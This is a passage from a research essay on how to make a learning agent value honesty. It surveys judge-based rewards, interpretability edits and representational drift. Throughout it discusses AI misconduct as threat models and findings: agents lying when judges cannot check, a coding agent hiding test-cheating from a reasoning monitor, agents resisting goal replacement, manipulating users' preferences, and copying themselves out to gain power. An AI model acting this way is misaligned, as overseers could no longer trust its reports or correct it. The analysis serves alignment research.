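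r = (g · x) / (‖g‖ ‖x‖)

CLIP stayed fixed while the agent learned. Similarity also depends on irrelevant features of the picture, so the team added a second sentence, "a humanoid robot", and could give extra weight to whatever distinguished the first sentence from this one. They also made the humanoid look more realistic and moved the camera, because CLIP had learned mostly from ordinary pictures.

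The humanoid learned to kneel, sit in the lotus position, stand up, raise its arms and do the splits, each with a 100% success rate. It succeeded 64% of the time at putting its hands on its hips, and never at standing on one leg or crossing its arms. It learned to kneel only with the largest of the CLIP models that Rocamonde and colleagues tried. They attributed the failures to CLIP's limitations, such as poor spatial reasoning.

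The experiment avoids part of the timing problem. The designers named the target in English before the agent had learned anything, and the agent learned to produce it. But kneeling is an easier target than honesty, because kneeling is a visible pose, and a person can look honest while lying.

Language models can judge less visible qualities. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a checklist for each training question, and a second model scored answers against it. Training on these scores improved performance on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, by up to about 30% compared with training on a single overall rating from a judge. Splitting a vague quality into specific checks apparently gives the agent a better signal.

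Such judges can also be easy to fool. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes models that were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a response matched it. They often accepted a response that was just a colon or the words "Thought process:". The team discovered this when an agent in training stopped solving problems and produced only such openings. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes predicts that a clever person paid for years to get high scores from a language model would become an expert at tricking it.

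### Rewards adapted to what users want

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for relying less on such judges. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which measure what happens in the world. For example, a person who has eaten a cake provides a better signal than an expert who has only read the recipe.

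No single measurement covers everything a user might want, so they suggest a reward function that adapts. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input, and output the reward. In the simplest case, it could be a weighted sum

r = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

where each g is a measurement and each w is a weight. If the user asked for better fitness, the network might give weight to heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user wanted to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the weights to increase that satisfaction. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels. The agent pursues the measurements, while a slower process uses a small amount of human feedback to choose which measurements it pursues.

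In his reply, Byrnes imagines 100 measurements and two large buttons marked "good" and "bad". He calls the possible combinations of the measurements a "100-dimensional snake pit" because he thinks every one would be dangerous if a powerful agent pursued it single-mindedly. For example, an agent rewarded for heart rate and steps might force its user to exercise forever. A system for choosing among the combinations doesn't help if all of them are bad.

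Silver and Sutton think people could correct bad rewards along the way. If an agent started making far too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set one another, and accept that this approach offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Byrnes agrees that such corrections work today. The programmer of the racing-game boat, for example, could edit its reward. But he argues that an agent that is good at planning will foresee the edit and plan around it. It could hide its intentions until nobody was able to correct it.

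The proposal also does little for honesty. Fitness can be measured by things like heart rate, but the main signal of honesty is whether the user believes the agent and is satisfied. Silver and Sutton note that the user's feedback can be the agent's overall objective, with the measurements as means to it. The system would then depend on the user's approval, much as a reward button does.

### Why the judge's concept may not become the agent's

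Even if a judge can recognise honesty, the agent may not come to value it. As with the earlier button presses, "seems honest" may predict the reward better than "is honest". According to Byrnes, an agent is more likely to come to value a concept if it is easy to learn, becomes active just before the reward, and correlates closely with the reward. If the reward arrives when a supervisor smiles, "the supervisor is smiling" meets all three conditions better than "I am being nice".

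He develops this into a general argument in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, where he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. The name comes from the school of psychology that ignored thoughts and studied outward behaviour. Reward buttons, reward models and model judges are usually behaviorist. They punish a lie only if somebody detects it, so they can't separate a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught.

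Suppose an agent has failed at ten tasks and must report on each one. An honest admission earns 2 points, and a false claim of success earns 10 if the judge believes it. The judge cannot check eight of the reports and has a 50% chance of catching a lie in each of the other two. The table gives the agent's average reward per report under two penalties for a caught lie.

| What the agent does | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 100 |
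|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Always lies | 7.0 | −1.0 |
| Lies only when the judge can't check | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Lying about everything scores higher than honesty with the small penalty and lower with the large one. The size of the penalty doesn't affect an agent that lies only when it is safe, which gets 10 points eight times and 2 points twice.

The designer could remove the incentive to lie by awarding 10 points for an honest admission, but the agent would then have no reason to complete the tasks. Better checking would help more, because each case the judge learns to check is one where lying may no longer earn more points than honesty.

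Byrnes expects the habit of safe lying to develop gradually. An agent might begin by leaving out a detail barely worth mentioning, and later deliberately hide what it has done. In the worst case, it would behave well in the laboratory while looking for a chance to copy itself onto the internet and gather money and power there. He argues that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to do this. For example, an agent that wanted to write an excellent scientific paper could use a copy outside the laboratory to run extra experiments or hire ghostwriters.

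An OpenAI experiment provides some evidence for the earlier part of this process. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues studied a coding agent that sometimes made tests pass without doing the work. A language model that saw only the agent's actions caught 60% of these cheats, and one that also read its written reasoning caught 95%. The team then penalized an agent during training whenever the monitor found evidence of cheating in its reasoning. With enough training, the agent still cheated but no longer revealed its intentions in its reasoning. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to avoid detection, but not that it wanted to escape or gain power.

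### Replies to Byrnes

One reply is that designers can set traps, giving the agent opportunities to cheat that look safe but aren't, and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes compares the agent to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been punished each time. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the gate open, the prisoner will still leave. He learned from the punishments which attempts fail, but he never stopped wanting to be free. Byrnes recommends traps as a check on the agent but doesn't expect them to change what it wants.

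Another argument is that "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will find out", so a learning algorithm might prefer it. Byrnes answers that algorithms easily learn exceptions when reward depends on them. For example, MuZero can learn to avoid the ghosts in *Pac-Man* except when they turn blue. He accepts that the agent could settle on the simpler rule if it had no evidence either way, but he thinks it will have been rewarded for breaking rules undetected.

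The outcome therefore depends on how often lies go undetected during training. If none did, the two motives would produce the same behaviour and the same rewards, so the reward wouldn't favour either. In the example with ten reports, undetected lies are common, and the reward clearly favours the less honest motive. Byrnes says that catching every violation, including subtle borderline cases, seems impossible, but that doesn't establish how many missed violations are enough to change an agent's motives.

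In the comments on Byrnes's essay, one critic argued that the judge only has to be good enough that the agent can't exploit it systematically, which is difficult but much easier than being perfect. People could start with a trustworthy human, have that person supervise a modest AI, and then have each AI help supervise the next. The critic complained that Byrnes assumed the agent would be very capable while its supervisors stayed flawed. Byrnes conceded that AI assistants could stop an agent from going far down the path to scheming, but maintained that even a few successes would leave it with the wrong desire. He compared it to a child who enjoys being high up on a climbing frame and decides to go to space. It's much easier to keep the child out of a rocket than to stop the child from wanting to go.

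The same critic pointed out that training usually rewards what an agent does over a limited period. A plan to seize power that succeeds only after that period would get no reward, so training shouldn't encourage it. Byrnes replied that this applies to much of today's AI but not to agents that plan as people do. His ten-year-old has a career plan for the next 30 years. The critic thought this justified saying only that scheming might happen, not that it was bound to. That more cautious conclusion seems right, given how little anyone knows about the motives of agents that don't exist yet.

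Developers have trained language models on human ratings for years without producing anything like Byrnes's worst case, which might also seem to count against his view. He attributes this to the models getting their abilities mainly from imitating people. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he estimates that 99% of the explanation for a language model's skilful output is that a person would have written something similar. A brain-like agent's actions would instead come almost entirely from plans that past rewards had made attractive. In July 2026 he still regarded language models as mainly imitators, but he expects more reinforcement learning to weaken the influence of imitation.

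A reward function could also take the agent's thoughts as input, as Byrnes thinks human social instincts do, and so detect lies that an outside judge could not. One reader objected that an agent might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity too. Byrnes partly agreed, and noted that some rewards based on internal activity, such as curiosity, don't solve the problem.

### When the agent understands more than its judge

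All these judges have to understand what they are judging. Some researchers expect supervisors to understand what agents do, because a judge that can inspect everything an agent does has an easier task than an agent trying to deceive it. Results from Go make this less certain, because a judge, like a Go program, can be more capable than its opponent in general and still have weaknesses that the opponent can find by practice. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It was not especially good at Go, but it had found positions in which KataGo made serious mistakes.

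The difficulty grows if the agent develops concepts that its judge lacks. Byrnes compares this to asking a language model trained only on pre-1930 text about the ethics of running a social media account. The model might answer sensibly if someone fairly explained screens, accounts and memes to it. But when the judge has to rely on the agent for the explanation, the agent can choose one that makes its own behaviour look good.

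Judging results instead of plans, as Silver and Sutton recommend, lets an agent surpass its judge. A patient can report that a headache has gone without understanding the drug that cured it. But the patient may not notice a side effect that appears years later, and can't tell whether the agent knew about it.

Other researchers at DeepMind have studied the opposite approach, known as MONA. In MONA, the judge approves each step according to how promising it looks, and the agent gets no extra reward if the step later turns out well. This gives the agent no incentive to carry out a long plan that the judge doesn't understand. Byrnes thinks it would also prevent the agent from being useful enough, since original long-term plans are much of what people want from AGI. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that strategies beyond human understanding are a benefit, and with the MONA researchers that they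 are a danger.

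## Attaching value to a concept once it has formed

An outside judge is useful because it has a concept of honesty before the agent does. But the agent may later form its own, and programmers could wait until it does. In the imaginary project, they would let the agent learn from February to June, find its honesty pattern, and attach value to that pattern directly. Their code would never have to refer to a concept that doesn't exist yet. However, they would have to recognise the pattern when it appeared, and the agent would need another goal until then.

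### Goals that refer to a learned model

An early version of this idea came out of research on a different problem. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had imagined giving an agent a "delusion box", which lets it replace what it observes with anything it likes. They argued that many agents whose goals depend on their observations would use the box to show themselves perfect results. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed making the goal depend on the agent's model of the world instead. Programmers can't name the parts of a model that the agent has yet to learn, so they write a specification, and the agent's code later looks for a part that fits it:

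1. Until time step M, the agent pursues a training goal that makes it explore and learn. Programmers can choose M themselves or let the agent set it by checking how accurate its predictions have become.
2. The agent adopts the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, meaning the one with the highest P(h | q) ρ(q). The term ρ(q) favours shorter models.
3. The code searches q for whatever matches the specification, which could include text, pictures or sounds. If the agent is to care about John Smith's health, the specification might contain his name, address and photograph.
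4. The agent switches to its mature utility function, a rule that scores situations as the model represents them.

The mature function is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

Here z is one possible history of the model's internal states, including things the agent can't see, and u_q is the score for that history. The agent averages the scores, weighting each by its history's probability.

In Hibbard's first example, the world has three true-or-false variables, and the agent can see two of them. It earns a point whenever its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed". One visible variable follows a rule that fails 1% of the time, and the hidden variable always equals that variable's previous value, so an agent that keeps watching can work out the hidden value. If it used a delusion box, it would lose track the next time the rule failed, which gives it a reason not to use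 one. In a second example, the agent must predict a variable that takes a new random value every fourth step. It averages 0.875 points per step if it watches and 0.5 if it blinds itself.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also concludes that agents have no incentive to delude themselves if their utility depends only on the actual state of the world, not on their observations of it. By contrast, an agent that values an observed reward signal does best by fixing the signal at its maximum.

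The weak point is the third step. The specification "the variable that is not observed" works in a world with exactly one such variable, but would fail in a world with none or several. Hibbard assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist and doesn't describe them. This is reasonable when the target is a man whose face and address are known. For honesty, the programmers would need a specification that distinguishes honesty from the appearance of it. They had the same difficulty when they tried to describe honesty by its relations to other concepts.

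### Learning which goal is the right one

Programmers might not have to settle on one specification. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents he called value learners, which start with a pool of possible utility functions and learn from evidence which of them to favour. The agent scores an outcome by averaging over the pool:

score = Σ_U P(U | evidence) × U(outcome)

If the agent is 60% sure that its user wants accurate reports and 40% sure that the user wants flattering ones, it gives accuracy more weight until further evidence arrives. Programmers can therefore be unsure about the goal, but they still have to supply the pool of candidate functions and a rule for what counts as evidence. A function that scores honest reports has to refer to honesty somehow, so the same timing problem arises for the functions in the pool.

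A value learner may also try to influence what it learns. Suppose accurate reports are difficult and would earn the agent 4 points, while flattering ones are easy and would earn 10. If the agent waits for the user to say which kind they want, and the probability that they will choose accurate reports is 0.6, it expects 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 points. If it can persuade the user to ask for flattery, and its rule accepts the answer regardless of how it was obtained, it expects 10 points without having to falsify its observations. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when certain kinds of agents have this incentive.

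### What a concept points to

Matching a specification to a model also assumes that there is something correct to match. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that this isn't guaranteed. People mostly care about latent variables, which they infer rather than observe directly. For example, someone may hope that a person who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even though they will never find out.

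An AI that learned only from people's judgements could miss what they care about. Suppose it shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. In one world a genocide happens in a remote country, but the pictures don't reveal it, so people rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. They rank worlds low only when mass graves appear in the news. The AI might conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

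The obvious remedy, aiming at what is actually happening rather than at people's estimates of it, is hard to apply when someone values a thing that doesn't exist. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for a person who wants real ghosts to be happy. If the AI adopts that person's model of the world, it will make bad predictions, but a better model will have no variable for ghosts. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions doesn't avoid the problem, because some actions may not fit the person's model, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted a premodern thinker's.

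Wentworth doesn't think every concept has this problem. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so even an alien could learn about one tree by studying another. Honesty is probably closer to trees than to ghosts, since any agent that deals with people benefits from knowing whether they mean what they say. But honesty depends on what the speaker believes, and an agent that modelled brains in much finer detail might have no single variable for belief.

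### Three ways to edit the agent

Several researchers have proposed ways to act on a concept after it has formed. Byrnes describes one in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), and Wentworth another in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Cannell, replying to Byrnes, suggests finding the proxy inside an earlier agent.

| Proposal | What programmers read | What they write | When |
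|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Activity that accompanies the words "human flourishing" | A very high value for that activity | Once the agent understands the words, but before it can interfere |
| Wentworth | The target concept and the process that searches for plans | The concept, as the goal of the search | Repeatedly during training |
| Cannell | The circuit that represents other agents and their interests in a trained agent | That circuit, as the proxy in the next agent | While the next agent is growing up |

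All three depend on interpretability, the study of what the activity inside a trained network represents.

### Setting the value of "human flourishing"

Byrnes gives the example of a person who hears someone they idolise say that the moon is the best thing there is. If the remark has a strong enough effect, the person may start collecting moon-themed cards, volunteer as an astronaut and oppose any villain who plans to blow up the moon. Byrnes thinks the brain's value function can assign a value to any concept, even when it makes little sense to call the thing good, as with the moon, which is neither an action nor a state of the world. Byrnes also thinks the value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts, so a high value for the moon affects every plan that involves it.

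Programmers could attach value to a concept an AGI has already learned by editing its value function. An agent exposed to a lot of human language will have learned what people mean by "human flourishing". The programmers would play it videos, record which neurons respond when somebody says those words, and assign a very high value to that pattern. They might also set all other values to zero.

Suppose programmers set the value of "human flourishing" to 10. If the concept makes up half of the thought "open a clinic", that plan gets a value of 5. Recharging the battery gets 0, so the agent might let its battery run out. If the agent reasoned that a charged battery would help it make people flourish, and that idea made up a fifth of the thought, recharging would get a value of 2. Byrnes doubts that a real agent could reason out every useful action this way. He suggests letting the old values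 fade gradually while the agent learns new ones for useful habits. But the agent's code doesn't distinguish means from ends, so the agent could come to prefer its habits to human flourishing. He expects a habit to get less value than the goal that makes it useful, and hopes this will be enough to prevent the problem.

The programmers could easily choose the wrong pattern. Neurons that respond when a character says "human flourishing" may represent a person saying those words, or a person saying them in a video, rather than the concept itself. Byrnes would check when else the neurons are active and what they connect to. He also warns that even an agent with the right concept might stop people from changing themselves so much that they no longer fit its idea of a human.

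Honesty would be harder to find this way than human flourishing. Byrnes describes a "first-person problem" with the target "I am being corrigible and helpful" (a corrigible agent lets people correct it). To find that pattern, programmers would have to record the agent while it was sincerely trying to help, but an agent that was only pretending would look the same. The target "I am being honest" has the same problem. Programmers could instead look for the pattern that responds to honest characters in films, but the agent might then like watching honest people without wanting to be honest itself.

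Byrnes doesn't expect the agent to fool itself into believing that people are flourishing. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't want to be tricked into thinking that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon. The agent would need a plan to deceive itself, and it would judge that plan by its current values.

The edit might not last if the agent keeps learning from its old reward function. If thoughts about flourishing brought no reward, their value would fade towards zero, as it did for unseen spiders. The programmers would need to change the reward as well. Byrnes has suggested a way to do this, although he calls it lousy. People would label videos second by second, marking examples of human flourishing, and the labels would train a short-term predictor, as the hardwired detector did in the spider example. The agent would get reward in proportion to how strongly its thoughts activated the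 predictor.

### Redirecting the search

Wentworth's procedure assumes that the agent has concepts that correspond roughly to human ones and contains a general process that searches for ways to achieve whatever goal it receives. Programmers would identify the target concept and the search process, then connect the two. Setting the goal directly would eliminate goal misgeneralisation, in which training produces a different goal from the intended one, but programmers would still have to choose a good goal.

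Wentworth expects that programmers would usually have to build the target from the agent's concepts rather than find it ready-made. He guesses that "what the user intends" will be easier to express than "human values". He doesn't consider the method safe enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one critic doubted that trained systems would contain a general search process. A system can't compare 10^100 plans, so it may consider only ten, and its behaviour will depend mostly on how it came up with them. Another commenter cited the chess program Stockfish, which relies on shortcuts specific to winning. Its tables of solved endgames would be useless if somebody redirected it to keep as many pawns as possible.

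Wentworth replied that some shortcuts work for many goals. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring walls, is a useful guide wherever the start and exit are. He added that people can work towards goals they never trained for, and mentioned a colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and set the rules for an online forum. Programmers would only have to replace an agent's top-level goal, and the agent could go on choosing its own subgoals. The critic accepted that a trained system could work like this but still expected real ones to be more specialised.

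The critic also pointed out that the procedure needs very good interpretability tools. A cruder tool might reveal that an agent was thinking about making pathogens, which would be enough to raise an alarm but not to write a new goal.

### Taking the proxy from an earlier agent

Cannell would train one agent to maturity, find the circuit it uses to represent other agents and their interests, and use that circuit as the proxy when training the next agent. The second agent would form its own version of the concept, and proxy matching would attach value to that version. Because finding the concept and attaching value to it happen in different agents, programmers can study the first agent for as long as they like, and the second has a usable signal from the start of its training.

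The circuit is harder to move to a second agent than a hardwired detector is, because its input comes from the rest of the first agent's world model. Programmers would have to copy enough of that model to turn the second agent's camera images into the patterns the circuit takes as input. The copied network would resemble the frozen judges that developers already use, and would have similar weaknesses.

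The circuit might also fail outside the world it developed in. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Cannell proposes raising the agents in simulated fantasy worlds where magic replaces technology. He argues that an agent raised in a cartoon world could see only a cartoon reality, and he counts this as a safety advantage. But it means a circuit from such an agent may not recognise a real person's distress.

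### Internal features as rewards

Researchers have already used a language model's internal activity as a training reward. *Features as Rewards* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an experiment on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Small classifiers flagged claims that the model had probably made up, based on its internal activity. The team used the classifiers' output as the reward for teaching the model to correct itself. The trained model was 58% less likely than the original to make things up, and did about as well on standard benchmarks.

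In this experiment, the model's activity already carried information about which claims were doubtful, and the researchers found it before they wrote the reward. But training against a readout can make it less reliable, because the model may learn to change the measured activity without changing the behaviour the readout is meant to track.

### What language models show about waiting

Pretrained language models are the closest existing test of waiting for a concept to form before attaching value to it. Their developers know when pretraining ends, and the resulting model can discuss honesty in detail. But it doesn't contain a separate list of values in which they could set honesty to 10. They usually have to train it further on examples and hope that the training affects the concept they intended.

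*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) studied how far such training carries over, using older Claude models. When a model was trained to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, its own misconduct in a test built on fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on cases similar to the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits.

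One explanation is that the advice and the stories changed how the model used a general concept of good conduct, while the similar cases taught it how to behave in one kind of situation. The experiments measured behaviour, so they don't establish which internal concepts changed, but they show that a model can have a suitable concept and still learn something narrower from examples of it.

Developers haven't solved this problem. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Programmers of a brain-like agent could have even more trouble. A language model learns its concepts from human writing, whereas an agent that learned mainly from its own experience might form concepts less like people's.

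### What the agent wants in the meantime

Until programmers attach the intended value, the agent must either learn without acting or have some other motivation. Byrnes suggests a passive first stage in which the agent only learns to predict what it sees. But he thinks the agent may need some time in a robot body to learn that the world is real and videos aren't, and an agent with a body needs some motivation to move it.

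In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers giving an AI simple, temporary goals that programmers know how to write, then replacing them once the AI can represent the intended ones. He points out that the AI might resist. An agent that wants to collect stamps can predict that it will collect fewer if somebody changes its goal. Hibbard proves a version of this. Under certain assumptions, an agent that can rewrite its own utility function won't do so, because it judges the change by the function it already has. The result is reassuring if the agent has the right goal, but it applies equally to an agent with a temporary one.

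Hibbard's agent switches goals on schedule because the switch is part of its program. But if it evaluated everything after the switch at step M by its training goal, it would have an incentive to delay the switch. If the switch depended on how accurate its predictions were, it could do this by deliberately predicting badly.

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, young agents seek their own empowerment, because almost any agent learns more and survives longer if it can influence its future. Concern for other people's empowerment gradually replaces this goal. Cannell's choice of temporary goal makes resistance more likely, since an agent that wanted power for itself would have good reason to resist the change. Cannell relies on the agents' ignorance of computers to keep them from foreseeing it.

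As a precaution, Bostrom suggests that programmers could hold back the AI's ability to scheme until they have installed the final goal, or include among its temporary goals a willingness to let them replace its other temporary goals. But that willingness would require concepts of programmers and goals, which a new agent lacks.

Another answer is to make the agent indifferent to the change. Armstrong presents an agent that has no motive to influence which values it ends up with. The usual method is compensation. Suppose an agent expects 10 points if it keeps its goal and 4 if programmers replace it. If the replacement comes with a bonus of 6 points, both options are worth 10, and the agent gains nothing by resisting. But it also gains nothing by helping, so it would have no reason to warn the programmers that their editing tool was broken. To set the bonus, the programmers would also need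 to know what the agent expected from each option.

### The lack of a clear moment to act

The agent might resist the change, which is a reason to make it early. Byrnes hopes that an agent will understand human flourishing some time before it is able and willing to copy itself, hide its thoughts or otherwise spoil the plan. He would make the edit during that interval, and he accepts that the programmers might miss the chance.

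The gap between when an agent understands a concept and when it can deceive may be especially short for honesty. To understand honesty fully, an agent has to know that people can say things they don't believe, and why they might. That is most of what it needs to know to deceive someone. By contrast, an agent might understand human flourishing long before it could plan a lie.

A brain-like agent also doesn't finish learning on a particular day. In June, its honesty pattern might respond to any statement that later turns out to be true. By September, it might distinguish an honest mistake from a lie. An edit in June would attach value to the cruder concept, but by September the agent might be able to interfere with the edit.

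One way around this is to edit the agent repeatedly. Wentworth would redirect the search many times, starting when it was only partly formed, so that the agent never spent long with a goal of its own. Hibbard suggests alternating between the training goal and the mature one, and lets the specification match a different part of the model as learning continues. But every edit is another chance to pick the wrong pattern, and an agent that noticed the edits could prepare for the next one.

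Programmers could also let the agent learn from people's approval and stop the updates while it still had good motives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes doubts that this would produce honesty, because he expects an agent to learn to seem honest first. There might then be no point at which it valued honesty but not yet the appearance of honesty. A direct edit doesn't depend on which concept comes first, but the programmers would still have to distinguish the pattern for honesty from the pattern for seeming honest.

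### Which targets programmers could install

By 2026 Byrnes was much more pessimistic about this kind of direct control than about adapting human social instincts. He still had ideas for making a brain-like agent pursue certain targets single-mindedly. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he writes that such a target probably has to have at least one of these features:

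- It is a single concept for the agent, not a long chain of reasoning.
- It is concrete.
- Something can immediately show whether the agent has achieved it.
- It concerns people's feelings.

An agent can see at once whether a button has been pressed, whereas a friend's happiness is a feeling. Byrnes doesn't know how to install something like "what an idealized version of us would want, if we knew more". In 2023, he similarly preferred human flourishing to "coherent extrapolated volition", a philosophical term for roughly that idea. He could recognise examples of people flourishing, but had no clear picture of what coherent extrapolated volition would look like in practice.

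Programmers may not be able to install the targets they need. Byrnes imagines asking an agent how to make superintelligent AI safe. If the agent wants people to be pleased with its answer soon, it will give a persuasive answer, which may be wrong. If it wants them to be pleased in the long run, it may try to take control and change what pleases them. Byrnes therefore also wants the agent to be scrupulously honest, but he doesn't think programmers can install honesty as another target. The only source of such honesty he can see is the agent's pride in being honest, which in people grows out of Approval Reward.

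## Keeping the target in place while the concepts change

Programmers might attach value to an agent's concept of honesty, either by editing the agent or by letting it grow up among honest people, but the connection could still break as the agent keeps learning and its world model changes. The concept can stay the same while the pattern of activity that represents it moves, so that the reward circuit reads from the wrong place. The concept itself can also split, merge with another or drop out of the agent's thinking, and then there may be no right place to read from.

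### A fixed readout and a turning code

Suppose a world model has only two neurons. Honesty produces the activity (1, 0), and flattery produces (0, −1), where a negative number means that a neuron fires less than usual. The reward circuit multiplies each neuron's activity by a fixed weight and adds the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

With weights of (1, 0), the output is 1 for honesty and 0 for flattery. Suppose further learning then rotates both patterns by an angle θ. Honesty becomes (cos θ, sin θ) and flattery becomes (sin θ, −cos θ), but the weights stay at (1, 0).

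| Turn | Output for honesty | Output for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 |

After the two patterns rotate by 60 degrees, the circuit's response to honesty falls by half, and it responds more strongly to flattery than to honesty. The world model can still tell the two apart just as easily, because their patterns remain at right angles. If the circuit's weights had rotated by the same angle, its outputs would still be 1 for honesty and 0 for flattery.

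The rule that trains a short-term predictor can adjust the weights if it is given correct labels. With a learning rate of 0.5, one example of honesty labelled 1 raises the output for honesty from 0.50 to 0.75. One example of flattery labelled 0 then lowers the output for flattery from 0.87 to 0.43. These two examples are enough to make honesty score higher than flattery again, but the programmers need a source of labels that still works this late.

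### Drifting codes in mice

Representational drift is a gradual change in how neurons respond to something familiar while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, studied it in the piriform cortex, a part of the mouse brain that many researchers believed identifies smells. They followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days, and tested the neurons' responses to four or eight neutral odours every eighth day. Only 2.8% of the neurons responded stably throughout. A simple classifier could identify the odours from any one day's activity, but a classifier trained on the first day did little better than guessing by the last. When it used only the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff, its accuracy fell from 74% to 33% (guessing would score 25%).

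The pattern for an odour turned a little over one degree a day on average. At a steady one degree a day, the 60-degree turn in the example would take two months.

Schoonover and colleagues also paired one odour with a foot shock. The mice kept fleeing from it for the rest of the experiment, although the piriform cortex's response to it drifted about as fast as its responses to neutral odours. Either the fear depended on a steadier signal elsewhere, or the circuits that receive the piriform cortex's output kept adjusting. Smell signals reach the olfactory bulb first, and *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports fairly stable responses there over months. A reward circuit connected to the bulb would have little drift to correct, but honesty has no equivalent early stage to which such a circuit could connect.

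Regular exposure slowed the drift. Patterns for odours that the mice smelled every day turned by 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar ones, but sped up to 1.0 once the daily exposure stopped. In the two-neuron example, honesty and flattery stay at right angles, so anyone who knew how far one had turned could find the other. But the experiment used chemically very different odours, and the similarities between their patterns changed. That would make it harder to find a lost concept by its relations to others.

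Drift is less disruptive in some other brain areas. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, analysed recordings from the parietal cortex of mice running through a virtual maze they already knew. A single set of weights, fitted to many days of recordings, could still estimate a mouse's position, though less accurately than weights fitted to each day separately. Changing the weights by about 12% to 25% per session recovered most of the lost accuracy. An error-correcting rule, essentially the one in the two-neuron example, could produce suitable changes, but it needed the mouse's true position as feedback.

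Some drift may require no adjustment. In *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, Haimerl and Machens (2025) propose that neurons often become more or less excitable while their connections stay the same. In their simulations, a readout trained on one day's excitability did badly on other days, but one trained across many days worked almost as well as possible on all of them.

A readout might also follow the drift without feedback. In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, Micou and O'Leary (2026) simulated a readout that starts with correct weights and then adjusts them using only information about which neurons fire together. If a neuron stops firing with its old group and joins another, the readout changes that neuron's weight. This readout stayed accurate long after a fixed one had fallen to chance. However, a change in the world can look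 like a change in the code. If an agent's honesty and flattery neurons begin to fire together, the code may have changed, or the agent may have met more people who flatter sincerely. Sudden jumps by a few neurons were easier to recognise than small shifts by all of them, and the mouse recordings they examined did contain jumps. Micou and O'Leary present their method as a best case and don't suggest that brains use it.

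### Drifting codes in machines

Artificial networks drift whenever training continues, including training by reward. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), reinforcement learning gradually replaced about 28% of a language model's active features.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how such changes affect a fixed readout. He trained small classifiers to detect things like harmful requests from the internal activity of two language models, froze the classifiers, and then altered the models. Storing a model's weights less precisely made little difference. Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, caused a large drop in accuracy in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Newly trained classifiers recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was usually still there. In a follow-up test, Duan fixed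 the old classifier in all 111 cases that needed repair by realigning the model's new activity with its old activity, without using any labels.

Comparisons with fixed examples can also help. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes classifiers that measure how similar a model's current activity is to its activity on a set of reference texts. When the model changes, its responses to the reference texts change too, so the comparison stays meaningful. With one set of references for the whole task, these classifiers lost much less accuracy than ordinary ones after the model was fine-tuned. Choosing references separately for each case gave mixed results.

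*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) reports the most direct test on a reinforcement learning agent. The agent had a learned world model, a reward head that predicted reward from the model's activity, and an actor that chose actions. It learned four small grid-world tasks one after another, while the world model and reward head continued to train on a record of everything it had experienced.

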